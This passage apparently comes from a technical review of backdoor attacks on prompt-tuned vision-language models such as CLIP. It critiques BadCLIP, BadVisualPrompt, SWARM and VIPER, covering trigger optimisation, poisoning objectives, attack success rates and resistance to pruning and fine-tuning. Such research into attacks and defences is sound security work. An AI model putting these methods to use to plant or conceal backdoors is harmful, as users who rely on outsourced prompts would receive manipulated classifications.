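Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to text features that the trigger cannot change. This explanation is incomplete, because the trigger could not change the text features of seen classes either, and it still worked 95% of the time there. If the target is the trained class, both tests use the same trigger, image encoder and target text feature. They differ only in the images and in the names of the classes that compete with the target.

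The new names are the more likely cause. Training adjusted the context vectors until the target's text feature extended further along the trigger's direction than those of the seen classes, but it did not do this for unseen names. In the example above, suppose an unseen class's text feature has a component along $d$ only 0.2 smaller than the target's. The trigger then adds $0.1\times0.2=0.02$ to the target's relative score, less than the 0.03 needed. One such class per image is enough to block the attack. CoOp has a similar weakness even without a backdoor, because context vectors tuned to one set of names work poorly with others.

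The images may also contribute, because the trigger was optimised on photographs of the seen classes and might shift other photographs less, or in another direction. Jindal and colleagues have some indirect evidence that a trigger need not be tailored to particular images. They trained image-conditioned prompts with a static, unoptimised noise pattern and still measured an average ASR of 97.65% on unseen classes. But they did not test fixed prompts, and an image-conditioned prompt can adjust the text features to compensate for a poor shift. Their pattern is also at least ten times as strong as Bai and colleagues' noise.

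Two tests that Bai and colleagues do not report could distinguish between the explanations. In the first, the model would classify triggered images from unseen classes using only the seen class names. In the second, it would classify triggered images from seen classes using the target name and the unseen class names. If the attack succeeded in the first test and failed in the second, the unseen class names would be the cause.

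If a customer adds classes to a model with a fixed prompt, the attack success rate on the same images cannot rise. Each new name leaves the existing text features unchanged and adds one more class that the target must outscore. How far the rate falls, if at all, depends on the names added. The published test does not measure this, because it replaced the images and all the competing class names at once.

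Bai and colleagues claim that a malicious prompt, unlike a small classifier on top of CLIP, keeps working on new classes. They base this on image-conditioned prompts, where the trigger can also change the text features of classes that the attacker never saw, so the claim has no support for fixed prompts.

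## Backdoors in prompts generated from the image

Bai and colleagues' main attack uses a prompt generated from the image, so the trigger can change the text features as well as the image features. Unlike the fixed-prompt version, this backdoor also worked on classes absent from training.

### How the trigger reaches the text features

A model with an image-conditioned prompt classifies a triggered image in four steps:

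1. The frozen image encoder turns the image into image features, which the trigger shifts slightly.
2. The two-layer context generator reads these features and produces the context vectors.
3. The frozen text encoder combines the context vectors with each class name and produces a text feature for every class.
4. CLIP compares the image features with all the text features and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity.

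The context generator receives image features rather than pixels, so a trigger can change the text features only by first changing the image features. A small change to the image features may be enough.

Let $V_\theta(x)$ be the context vectors computed from image $x$, where $\theta$ covers all the trained numbers in the add-on. The text feature of class $i$, scaled to length 1, now depends on the image:

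$$w_i(x)=\frac{g([V_\theta(x),c_i])}{\lVert g([V_\theta(x),c_i])\rVert}$$

Let $D(x)=w_t(x)-w_y(x)$ be the difference between the text features of the target class and the true class, and let $\Gamma=D(x+\delta)-D(x)$ be the change that the trigger makes in this difference. As with a fixed prompt, $u(x)$ is the scaled image feature, $\Delta$ is its shift and $m$ is the clean margin. The target's lead over the true class is then

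$$\underbrace{\Delta\cdot D(x)}_{\text{image term}}+\underbrace{u(x+\delta)\cdot\Gamma}_{\text{text term}}-m$$

With a fixed prompt, the text term $\Gamma$ is zero, so the image term alone must exceed the margin. For an unseen class with a margin of 0.03 and an image term of 0.02, the attack then fails. If the triggered prompt adds a text term of 0.03, the target leads by 0.02, which at a temperature of 0.01 makes it about seven times as likely as the true class.

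The text term also eases the conflict between the attack and clean accuracy, because the context generator can change the prompt for triggered images without changing it for clean ones. A fixed prompt can't do this because it is the same for every image. Suppose the trigger shifts every image feature by 0.1 along some direction, while clean image features differ from their average by at most 0.02 along it. A hidden unit in the generator can output zero until a feature exceeds the clean average by 0.05 in that direction. Its output is then zero for every clean image and between 0.03 and 0.07 for triggered ones, and the next layer can turn that output into a large change in the context vectors.

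### Training in two phases

Bai and colleagues train the context generator and the trigger with two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\min_{\theta,\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}}(\theta,\delta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4$$

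These are the same two terms as in the fixed-prompt objective, except that $\theta$ replaces the fixed context vectors. The trigger appears only in the triggered loss, so training optimises it only for the attack, while the context generator is trained on both losses. The limit of 4 out of 255 applies to every colour value, so a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124.

Bai and colleagues first train only the trigger for three epochs, leaving the context generator at its random starting values. They then train both together for ten epochs at a much lower learning rate. They added the first phase because training both from the start gave worse results. The gain is almost entirely in clean accuracy. Without the first phase, clean accuracy fell from 79.55% to 78.10% on seen classes and from 69.86% to 67.80% on unseen ones, averaged over 11 datasets. The attack success rate (ASR) was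 still 99.64% on seen classes and 98.43% on unseen ones.

The resulting noise is hard to see. Across the datasets, triggered images had an average structural similarity of 0.964, where 1 means identical, and the reported signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to a typical change of about 2.4 per colour value. Weaker noise also works. When Bai and colleagues varied the noise limit, clean accuracy and ASR hardly changed between 1 and 4, and fell only below 1.

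### Results on seen and unseen classes

The main experiment covers 11 datasets, from general object photographs to flowers, textures and satellite images. Bai and colleagues trained on half of each dataset's classes, with 16 images per class, and tested on both halves. They used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 vision transformer as the image encoder and averaged the results over three runs.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, seen: CoCoOp / backdoored | ASR, seen | Clean accuracy, unseen: CoCoOp / backdoored | ASR, unseen |
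|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 75.98% / 75.67% | 99.90% | 70.43% / 70.33% | 99.40% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 97.96% / 97.83% | 99.70% | 93.81% / 93.43% | 99.23% |
| OxfordPets (pet breeds) | 95.20% / 93.87% | 98.70% | 97.69% / 84.03% | 99.23% |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 70.49% / 70.10% | 99.80% | 73.59% / 72.63% | 99.80% |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 94.87% / 93.13% | 99.90% | 71.75% / 73.53% | 99.93% |
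| Food101 (dishes) | 90.70% / 89.60% | 99.07% | 91.29% / 90.60% | 98.73% |
| FGVCAircraft (aircraft models) | 33.41% / 34.17% | 99.93% | 23.71% / 31.83% | 99.43% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 79.74% / 78.70% | 99.70% | 76.86% / 76.53% | 99.30% |
| DTD (textures) | 77.01% / 74.93% | 98.93% | 56.00% / 49.77% | 96.93% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87.49% / 86.33% | 99.27% | 60.04% / 53.40% | 97.73% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 82.33% / 80.70% | 99.77% | 73.45% / 72.37% | 99.47% |
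| Average | 80.47% / 79.55% | 99.52% | 71.69% / 69.86% | 99.02% |

The attack works almost equally well on every dataset, including the aircraft photographs, where the model classifies only about a third of clean images correctly. Its effect on clean accuracy varies much more. With the backdoored prompt, clean accuracy on seen classes drops by at most about two points. On unseen classes, it drops by almost 14 points on pet breeds and more than 6 on both textures and satellite images, but rises by 8 on aircraft. Unseen-class accuracy on the other seven datasets drops by a quarter of a point on average.

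Jindal and colleagues needed backdoored models to test their detector, so they repeated the attack on ten of the datasets, leaving out the cars. Their average ASR was 99.04% on seen classes and 96.70% on unseen ones, with a low of 90.16% on unseen textures, which is good independent confirmation that the attack works. However, their clean accuracy figures change where the backdoor appears to do damage. The table shows how much accuracy the backdoored prompt gained or lost on unseen classes compared with a clean CoCoOp prompt.

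| Dataset | Bai and colleagues | Jindal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | −13.7 points | −3.9 points |
| Satellite images | −6.6 | +0.3 |
| Textures | −6.2 | −6.6 |
| Human actions | −1.1 | −4.1 |
| Aircraft models | +8.1 | −0.6 |
| Average of the ten shared datasets | −1.9 | −1.4 |

The average drop in accuracy is similar in both sets of results, but the loss on textures is the only large change that appears in both. The 8-point gain on aircraft seems to come from a weak baseline, since the clean prompt in Bai and colleagues' comparison scored 23.71% and Jindal and colleagues' scored 31.97%. On satellite images, the two clean prompts differ by more than 12 points. Jindal and colleagues trained only one clean and one backdoored model per dataset for this attack, so chance may account for some of their figures too.

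Poor accuracy on new classes is therefore a weak warning sign for a customer. The loss on pet breeds, which at first seemed large enough to reveal the backdoor, was under 4 points in the rerun, and clean prompts can differ from each other by more than that.

### Transfer to other datasets, models and tasks

When Bai and colleagues applied their ImageNet prompt to the ten other datasets, ASR was 99.77% on textures and 100% on the other nine, for an average of 99.98%. On ImageNet itself, ASR was 99.93%. The amount of training data may help explain these consistently high rates. The ImageNet prompt was trained on 16,000 images, 16 for each of 1,000 classes, while a prompt trained on the five seen classes of satellite images had 80.

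The trigger can produce the attacker's chosen answer only if the target's name is on the customer's list of classes. The target is apparently still the first ImageNet class, and an app that tells dishes apart has no reason to list an unrelated object. Without the name, the trigger might still cause mistakes. An attacker who plans to spread one prompt across many tasks would therefore need a target that many customers use. Bai and colleagues do not test what happens when the target is missing.

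This problem mostly disappears when the customer has the same classes but different-looking images. Bai and colleagues tested the ImageNet prompt on four variants of ImageNet: a newly collected test set, sketches, photographs chosen because models misclassify them, and renditions such as paintings. ASR was between 99.70% and 100%. Clean accuracy averaged 59.35%, against 59.91% for CoCoOp without a backdoor. Plain CLIP's four scores average 57.18%, although the paper gives their average as 55.96%.

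The attack also works with other base models, at least when the attacker trains a new prompt for each one. With ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder, ASR exceeded 99% on the three datasets tested. Bai and colleagues also attacked two models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on a different collection of web images. On human actions, a model with a pretrained language model as its text encoder reached an ASR of 98.81%, and a much larger model reached 99.90%. Both backdoored prompts raised clean accuracy by about 4 points over the unadapted models, but there is no clean CoCoOp prompt for comparison, so the effect of the backdoor itself on clean accuracy in OpenCLIP is unknown.

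In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) copied fixed prompts and their triggers from one medical version of CLIP to another without retraining. Backdoors moved from one chest X-ray model to another stayed almost fully effective, but those moved in the opposite direction weakened considerably. An image-conditioned prompt would probably transfer less well, because its context generator is trained on the image features of one encoder.

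For image-text retrieval, Bai and colleagues trained a backdoored prompt on 3% of the training data of Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. With this prompt, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 85.2% of clean images, compared with 85.9% for clean CoCoOp and 83.0% for plain CLIP. The attack had a 98.3% success rate and lowered clean performance by less than a percentage point relative to clean CoCoOp.

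### How much the image features contribute

The trigger changes both the image features and the text features, and researchers disagree about how much each change matters. Bai and colleagues credit the combination of the two. To separate their effects, they computed the image features and the prompt independently, each from either the clean or the triggered image. For all four combinations, they measured the similarity between the image features and the target class's text feature. The average similarity was highest when the image features and the prompt both came from the triggered image.

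This fits their account but does not measure how much each of the two changes contributes. The comparison covers only similarity to the target class, whereas the model's answer depends on the target's lead over the other classes. A prompt that raised the similarity of every class by the same amount would raise the values in this test without changing any answer. The attack success rate in the two mixed combinations would show how often each change is enough by itself, but Bai and colleagues do not report it.

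Bai and colleagues' other evidence is a t-SNE plot, which places similar feature vectors close together in two dimensions. Triggered images tend to form one cluster in an ordinary image classifier with a backdoor, but in this plot of ten ImageNet classes they still grouped by class. Bai and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the triggered prompts contribute a lot to the attack.

That inference is weak. If the trigger shifted every image feature by the same amount in the same direction, the groups would stay as far apart as before, however large the shift. Khan and colleagues also found that the groups did not collapse in an attack on fixed prompts, where the trigger cannot change the text features. That attack still had a success rate above 90% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Triggered images can therefore stay in separate groups even when an attack works without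 changing the text features.

Jindal and colleagues plotted the image features and the context generator's output for clean and triggered versions of images from outside the training classes. The image features of the two versions largely overlapped, but the context vectors produced from the triggered images formed one tight cluster. In their account, the trigger barely changes the image features, and the context generator amplifies this small change into a large change in the text features. They add that a similar change to the image hardly affects the text features of a clean model, so the amplification comes from the malicious training.

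The collapse suggests that the model in effect has a second, malicious prompt, the same for nearly all triggered images, that replaces the normal one whenever the trigger is present. This second prompt never has to classify clean images correctly, so training can shape it entirely to favour the target. That may be why it still works against unseen class names, while a malicious fixed prompt, which must also classify clean images correctly, does not. Using the collapsed context vectors as a fixed prompt on clean images would test this explanation. If the text features largely determine the prediction, the model should assign those images to the target class as well.

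The evidence that the image features contribute little is less convincing. Jindal and colleagues show the overlap in a plot but do not measure it numerically. In the earlier example of the dog and the wolf, turning the image feature by less than 3 degrees in the right direction was enough to change the answer, and a plot could easily hide a turn that small. The fixed-prompt version of the attack reached 95% on seen classes under the same pixel limit, so noise this faint can probably move the image features far enough to change the answer when training requires it.

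The audit by Xiang and colleagues suggests the opposite, since the trigger had no visible effect with a clean prompt. The image shift alone was evidently not enough in that model. But their reproduction may differ from the original attack, because two of its results are hard to reconcile with a frozen image encoder. Its clean accuracy of 97.92% is close to the 97.1% to 97.6% they report for three attacks on the encoders themselves, and they report that it also succeeds when a later system reuses only the image features.

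The trigger has to change the image features somewhat, because the context generator has no other input. Jindal and colleagues found that a trigger confined to about 3% of the pixels reached an ASR of only 52% on unseen classes, which they attribute to the weak signal reaching the context generator. The text features very likely carry the backdoor to unseen classes. Nobody has yet measured how much the image and text features each contribute on seen classes.

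### What the tests leave out

Bai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the attacker needs complete knowledge of the base model. Their method also requires control of the whole training process, but a weaker attacker may not need the full method. Jindal and colleagues tested a static noise pattern that worked about as well, and they poisoned only 10% of the training images. They present this as an attack by the provider, but an outsider who can add images to the training set may also be able to carry it out.

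The main experiments also use one target class per dataset. Khan and colleagues, working with fixed prompts, tried every class as the target and averaged the results. Without a similar test for image-conditioned prompts, it is hard to say whether some classes are much harder to target than others.

A bigger gap is that the trigger is purely digital. Jindal and colleagues describe scaling the noise by the constants that CLIP uses to normalise its input, which suggests that they added it after resizing and cropping. An attacker who uploads an image file has to add the noise earlier, so compression, resizing or cropping may damage it. Saving the image would erase the weakest noise that Bai and colleagues tested, because ordinary image files store colour values as whole numbers and a change of 0.1 would be rounded away. Neither team reports ASR after compression or resizing. The backdoor might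 tolerate some damage to the noise, since Jindal and colleagues could activate it with noise patterns reconstructed without access to the original.

In the closest direct test, Khan and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to triggered medical images. This weakened the attack without stopping it, reducing its success rate from 82–100% to 45–88%. Blurring the images left the rate at 52–91%. An attack that relied on faint noise alone would probably succeed less often. Khan and colleagues used noise that could be twice as strong as Bai and colleagues', and they also added a 24 × 24 pixel patch in the corner of the image, which is likely to survive compression better than noise does.

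Bai, Jindal, Khan and their colleagues also do not test physical triggers, which a camera would have to photograph. *Under the Skin* (2026), a paper on backdoors in multimodal language models, cites a practical physical attack on large vision-language models, but those models generate text, unlike CLIP classifiers with a learned prompt. The groups' experiments also use only standard collections of images and captions, so they provide little evidence about the security-sensitive uses that Bai and colleagues mention, such as autonomous driving.

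Some prompt-learning methods, such as MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning), put learned vectors into both encoders. None of the three teams attacks such a method, and Khan and colleagues leave multimodal prompts to future work. The results for CoCoOp may not apply to MaPLe, because MaPLe's vectors stay the same for every image once trained and a trigger therefore could not change its text features. A backdoor would have to rely more on the vectors in the image encoder, which are processed together with the triggered image.

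## Backdoors in visual prompts

The image encoder processes a visual prompt together with the trigger, so even a fixed visual prompt, unlike a fixed text prompt, can affect how the model responds to the trigger. A visual prompt can be a pixel prompt, usually a border around the image, or a token prompt, which is inserted inside the encoder and so requires access to the model's internals.

Researchers have planted backdoors in both kinds, but only the pixel attack has a clear test on CLIP.

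| Attack | Add-on | Base models tested |
|---|---|---|
| BadVisualPrompt (Huang and colleagues) | border of learned pixels | CLIP (ViT-B/32) and three convolutional image classifiers |
| SWARM (Yang and colleagues) | 50 learned tokens and one "switch" token | three image classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, none of them CLIP |
| VIPER (Liu and colleagues) | network that generates tokens from the image | ViT-B/16, training data not stated, and three smaller tests on DeiT, another vision transformer |

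### How a border of pixels holds a backdoor

Let $v$ be the pixel prompt, $T(x)$ the image with the trigger and $u$ the image feature scaled to length 1. The text features $w_i$ come from ordinary hand-written prompts and stay fixed. The trigger shifts the image feature by

$$\Delta_v(x)=u(T(x)+v)-u(x+v)$$

and the target class $t$ overtakes the true class $y$ when

$$\Delta_v(x)\cdot(w_t-w_y)>u(x+v)\cdot(w_y-w_t)$$

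The condition is the same as for a fixed text prompt, except that the add-on now affects the image features on both sides. The attacker can look for a border that makes the encoder respond strongly to the trigger while leaving clean images with a comfortable margin.

Such a border can exist only because the encoder is nonlinear. If the encoder just added up a contribution from each pixel, the trigger would change its output by $f(T(x))-f(x)$ regardless of the border. In a real encoder, the effect of one group of pixels depends on the others, so the border can make the model more responsive to the trigger.

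Huang and colleagues train the border with a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x+v)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[-\log p(t\mid T(x)+v)\big]$$

The two terms play the same roles as in Bai et al.'s BadCLIP, but here a larger $\lambda$ gives the attack more weight at the expense of clean accuracy. The main experiments poison 5% of the training images and use $\lambda=1$, which gives the clean and poisoned sets equal total weight. Each poisoned image therefore counts about 20 times as much as a clean one.

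The trigger is a black-and-white patch with sides one sixteenth as long as the image's. On CIFAR-10 it measures 2 × 2 pixels, or 14 × 14 after the image is enlarged to 224 × 224 for the model. It sits in the bottom right corner, within the 30-pixel border. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with "automobile" as the target.

| Base model | Clean accuracy: clean / backdoored border | ASR with clean border | ASR with backdoored border |
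|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.94% / 92.95% | 9.93% | 99.99% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 54.99% / 54.75% | 9.33% | 99.94% |
| BiT-M, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-21K | 61.91% / 62.45% | 10.56% | 100.00% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on Instagram photographs | 64.22% / 63.07% | 9.91% | 99.50% |

With a clean border, the attack success rates (ASRs) match the 10% baseline for ten classes, so the patch has no effect without the malicious border. Bai and colleagues' test of fixed text prompts lacked this control. CLIP gave similar results on satellite images and house numbers, where the malicious border produced an ASR of at least 99.94% and reduced clean accuracy by about half a point.

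One border can also hold several backdoors. Huang and colleagues placed patches at the bottom left, bottom centre and bottom right, gave each position its own target class and poisoned 2% of the training images for each. On CLIP, the average ASR was between 98.95% and 99.95% across the three datasets. ResNet-50 averaged only 78.47% on satellite images, mainly because one of the three targets reached only 47.11%.

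CLIP was generally the easiest model to attack, but it sometimes failed to learn very small triggers. On satellite images of 64 × 64 pixels, a 2 × 2 black-and-white patch reached an ASR of 13.80%, while an all-white patch of the same size reached 98.65%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two-colour pattern is too complex for so few pixels.

Training a border on CIFAR-10 took about 7 hours on a cluster with A100 graphics cards, which is another reason to outsource it. However, a CLIP user may not need the border at all, because CLIP's accuracy held up when Huang and colleagues removed it entirely while testing defences.

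### Distance between the trigger and the prompt

The trigger's position makes little difference in an ordinary backdoored model, but with a pixel prompt it can determine whether the attack works. Using ResNet-50 as the base model, Huang and colleagues moved a larger trigger (28 × 28 pixels after enlargement) diagonally across CIFAR-10 images and measured its distance from three shapes of prompt.

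| Prompt | Distance from trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Border, 30 pixels wide | 0 (overlapping) | 99.95–100% |
| | 26 pixels | 84.08% |
| | 54 pixels | 17.76% |
| Stripe, 30 × 224 pixels | 0 (overlapping) | 99.93% |
| | 19 pixels | 68.07% |
| | 68 pixels | 19.48% |
| | 117 pixels | 20.85% |
| Square, 80 × 80 pixels | 0 (overlapping) | 99.98% |
| | 18 pixels | 21.64% |
| | 67 pixels | 20.92% |

Reducing the overlap between the trigger and the border from all 784 pixels to 108 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only 0.05 points. The attack weakened quickly once there was a gap between them, although clean accuracy with the border stayed between 52.6% and 54.2%.

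Distance cannot be the only factor, because the border reached 84% at 26 pixels while the square reached only 22% at 18 pixels. The border has more than three times the area of the square, and in that position it runs past the trigger on two sides. The amount of prompt near the trigger may therefore matter more than the shortest gap between them. The square and the stripe were also poor prompts overall, with clean accuracy of only 30% to 34%.

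The effect likely arises because each layer of a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 combines neighbouring positions, so a trigger in the middle of the image and a border at the edge influence each other only after many layers. By then, the network may have discarded much of the detail of a small patch.

Huang and colleagues tried nine trigger positions on each model, and CLIP was the only one on which the attack was not weaker with the trigger at the centre. They attribute CLIP's strong results to its "high capacities", but its architecture offers a more specific explanation. The version they used divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide. The 30-pixel border lies in the 24 outer patches, and a small trigger at the centre fits inside the middle one. A vision transformer lets all patches exchange information from the first layer, so the distance between the trigger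 and the border is no obstacle.

No experiment isolates this cause, because CLIP was the only transformer in the comparison and also had different training data. Architecture is unlikely to explain everything, since the two ResNet-50 models responded very differently when Huang and colleagues optimised the trigger. Testing the version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder would help to separate the effects of architecture and training.

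The team first tried simpler ways to make the central trigger work on ResNet-50. Enlarging it to 8 × 8 pixels on the original image, or poisoning 15% of the training data, raised ASR only to about 33%. Increasing $\lambda$ raised ASR further but substantially lowered clean accuracy. They then trained the trigger's pattern and the border together, updating the border twice for each trigger update. This roughly doubled the training time.

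With a 4 × 4 trigger, this gave an ASR of 99.94% on CLIP, 96.40% on BiT-M, 92.96% on the Instagram model and 61.56% on ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues describe the results as "consistently high", which is too generous for ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, the optimised trigger also sent 26.60% of images to the target with a clean border, so it worked partly as an ordinary adversarial perturbation. On CLIP that rate was 9.97%, no higher than chance, so the backdoor still depended on the malicious border.

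### A token that switches the backdoor on

SWARM, the attack by Yang and colleagues, uses tokens inside the encoder. It starts from visual prompt tuning, with 50 learned tokens $P$, and adds the switch token $S$ that the hosting service attaches or removes. Three losses train the backdoor to work only when $S$ is present:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(P,\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(P;x,y)+\ell(P;x+\delta,y)\big]$$

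$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(S,\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(P,S;x,y)+\ell(P,S;x+\delta,t)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big\lVert F(P;x)-F(P,S;x)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, with the label as its last argument, $\delta$ is faint noise that changes no colour value by more than 4 out of 255, and $F$ is the feature that the model passes to its final classification layer. The first loss pushes predictions towards the correct class for both clean and triggered images when the switch is off. The second pushes predictions towards the correct class for clean images and the target class for triggered ones when the switch is on. The third keeps the features of clean images nearly the same in both states and has a weight of 100 in the total.

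In each training step, the attacker first updates the 50 ordinary tokens and the trigger with the clean loss, then freezes those tokens and updates the switch token and the trigger with the other two losses. This trains the trigger to be harmless in one state and effective in the other. It can work because a transformer's layers process all the tokens together, so the switch token can change how the layers process traces of the trigger.

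The main tests cover 17 tasks from the VTAB-1k benchmark, with 800 training images per task. The tasks range from recognising flowers to estimating the angle of an object, which helps explain the modest average accuracy.

| State of the model | Correct on clean images | Correct on triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.48% | – | – |
| Switch token removed | 61.50% | 60.82% | – |
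| Switch token attached | 59.95% | – | 97.90% |

With the switch token removed, the model is as accurate as one without a backdoor. Attaching it lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and by about 4 points on flowers and scenes. Neither the token nor the trigger has much effect alone. The model assigned 14.36% of images to the target class with only the token, and 11.87% with only the trigger. Some of those images must have belonged to the target class already, since several tasks have ten classes or fewer. *BadBone* also requires a prompt and a trigger together, but its backdoor is in the base model.

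The distillation loss helps keep the attack hidden while the switch is on. Removing it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 76.36% to 69.75%. Removing the switch token lowered clean accuracy to 36.64% and ASR to 66.38%.

That last result does not rule out backdoors in ordinary learned tokens, because no model could have met the test's requirements. Without a switch, the losses require the same model to classify the same triggered image both correctly and as the target. The model gave the target class for 66% of triggered images and the correct class for 26%, so it met each requirement on only some of the images. An attacker who wants a permanent backdoor would drop the requirement for correct answers on triggered images.

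SWARM also worked on the Swin and ConvNeXt architectures, with ASRs of 97.66% and 96.64% on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues did not try the attack on CLIP, but it would probably carry over, because the transformer versions of CLIP's image encoder accept extra tokens in the same way and CLIP's text features could replace the classification layer.

An attacker with less power than a malicious host can also backdoor token prompts. *Attack On Prompt* (2024) studies models that learn a series of tasks by training prompts for a frozen vision transformer. The attacker cannot see inside the model and adds poisoned images with correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose them.

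### Tokens generated from the image

VIPER, published by Liu and colleagues in May 2026, replaces the fixed tokens with a small network that generates new ones for each image. It is the visual counterpart of the context generator in CoCoOp. At selected layers, the network $g_\phi$ reads the features $h_{l-1}$ coming from the layer before and produces extra tokens, which the model appends to the current layer's output:

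$$\tilde h_l=[h_l,\ g_\phi(h_{l-1})]$$

The standard version adds eight tokens at each of layers 3, 6 and 9. These tokens should help the model classify clean images correctly while steering triggered images to the target class. The generator can respond to traces of the trigger that have already passed through several layers, and it can intervene again at later layers.

As in Bai et al.'s BadCLIP, the training loss is the sum of a clean loss and a triggered loss. Training uses 16 images per class and limits the noise to 4 out of 255. The generator has 2.3 million trained parameters, about 66 times as many as CoCoOp's add-on, but it increases the processing time per image only from 5.16 to 5.22 milliseconds.

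To find out what generating the tokens contributes, Liu and colleagues trained ordinary fixed tokens with the same kind of trigger.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, fixed tokens | Clean accuracy, generated tokens | Gain from generating tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 76.6% | 90.0% | 13.4 points |
| OxfordPets | 87.9% | 94.4% | 6.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.4% | 75.2% | 4.8 |
| Caltech101 | 90.5% | 93.3% | 2.8 |
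| UCF101 (human actions) | 80.7% | 82.4% | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 90.9% | 91.4% | 0.6 |
| Average | 82.8% | 87.8% | 5.0 |

The backdoor works equally well with both kinds of token, with an ASR above 99.7% on every dataset, which confirms that SWARM's poor result without a switch came from its conflicting goals. The two kinds differ in clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to a "functional conflict", in which the same fixed tokens have to serve both clean and triggered images. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it trains neither the fixed tokens nor the generator without a backdoor. The generator might work better than fixed tokens on these tasks with or without an attack.

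The comparison with SWARM is weaker still. Liu and colleagues' SWARM figures for Caltech101, pets and textures match those in Yang and colleagues' own paper to the second decimal. Those results came from training on VTAB-1k's 800 images per task, whereas VIPER used 16 per class, so the 8- to 13-point advantage in clean accuracy does not come from a like-for-like test.

It is also unclear how far the VIPER results apply to CLIP. Liu and colleagues describe the base model as a ViT-B/16 with a classification layer and never mention CLIP, but they do not state what data it was trained on. They also applied a generator trained on ImageNet-100 to five other datasets "zero-shot", without retraining. CLIP can classify images from a new dataset using only the class names, but a classifier with a fixed list of outputs would need a new final layer for each dataset. Liu and colleagues do not explain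 which approach they used.

In that transfer test, ASR averaged 99.96%, but the "accuracy-booster" add-on lowered clean accuracy on new tasks from 83.13% to 81.43%. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' ImageNet prompt gave almost no benefit outside ImageNet.

### Are the useful and malicious functions fused?

The most ambitious claim about VIPER is that nobody can remove its backdoor without destroying its usefulness, a property Liu and colleagues call "functional fusion". Their conference abstract describes the two functions as "inseparably fused" and the defender's dilemma as "unsolvable", while another version of the paper uses "tightly fused" and "formidable". The evidence consists of two experiments on ImageNet-100, a pruning test and a mathematical argument.

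In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues examined where the functions are stored. In the trained generator, 94.49% of the weights are almost zero. They called the largest 5% of the remaining weights the core, which is roughly 6,000 weights, or 0.27% of the total. They tested the core and the other active weights separately.

| Weights kept | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.44% | 100.00% |
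| Core only (0.27%) | 91.10% | 100.00% |
| Other active weights only (5.24%) | 86.40% | 1.52% |
| None (base model alone) | 86.16% | 0.00% |

The core contains both functions, but they may not share the same weights. Six thousand weights are enough for two separate mechanisms, and any mechanism with a strong effect is likely to use large weights. A hidden unit that stays at zero for clean images and responds only to the trigger would also be in the core, and a defender could remove it without affecting clean accuracy. Testing whether the functions share weights would require looking inside the core for weights that matter only for triggered images.

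The dilemma also looks less severe in the table. Removing the core nearly eliminates the backdoor and returns accuracy to about the level of the base model. The user loses the 5 points that the add-on had provided, just as they would by uninstalling it. That may disappoint someone who installed it for the accuracy, but it is not the "collapse" in usefulness that Liu and colleagues describe.

The pruning test is even less informative. VIPER kept an ASR of nearly 100% after Liu and colleagues pruned 90% of the generator's weights, while a LoRA-based attack failed after 60%. If they pruned the smallest weights first, as is usual, they removed only weights that were almost zero, since these make up more than 94% of the generator. The core experiment suggests that VIPER would still work after losing 99.7% of its weights in this order. A generator with a backdoor but no fusion would also pass the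 test if its weights were equally sparse.

The second experiment is meant to show that the functions are inseparable. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator for one epoch on triggered images with random labels. ASR dropped from 100% to 0%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.44% to 2.52%. They conclude that the same weights must perform both functions.

Random labels would probably do this to almost any add-on with enough influence over the model. When labels are unrelated to the images, the best strategy is to ignore the image and give every class the same probability. The triggered images differ from clean ones only by faint noise, so a generator that learns to suppress their content will probably suppress the content of clean images too. The fall in ASR is also expected, because almost all the new labels differ from the target class.

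The size of the fall in accuracy also counts against the conclusion. If fine-tuning had only destroyed the generator's useful function, accuracy should have returned to about 86%, as it did when Liu and colleagues removed the core. Instead it fell to 2.52%, close to the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. The fine-tuned generator was producing tokens that prevented the base model from recognising images it could classify without them. Fine-tuning would have caused this new damage whether or not the two functions had been fused.

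Experiments on ordinary backdoored models support part of this explanation. *BaDExpert* (2023) reports that fine-tuning such models on a few clean images with wrong labels, including random ones, ruins clean accuracy but leaves the backdoor intact. Wrong labels can therefore destroy a model's usefulness even when its two functions are separable. Unlike VIPER's experiments, these used clean images, so the new labels never directly contradicted the response to the trigger. They also changed the model itself rather than a small add-on.

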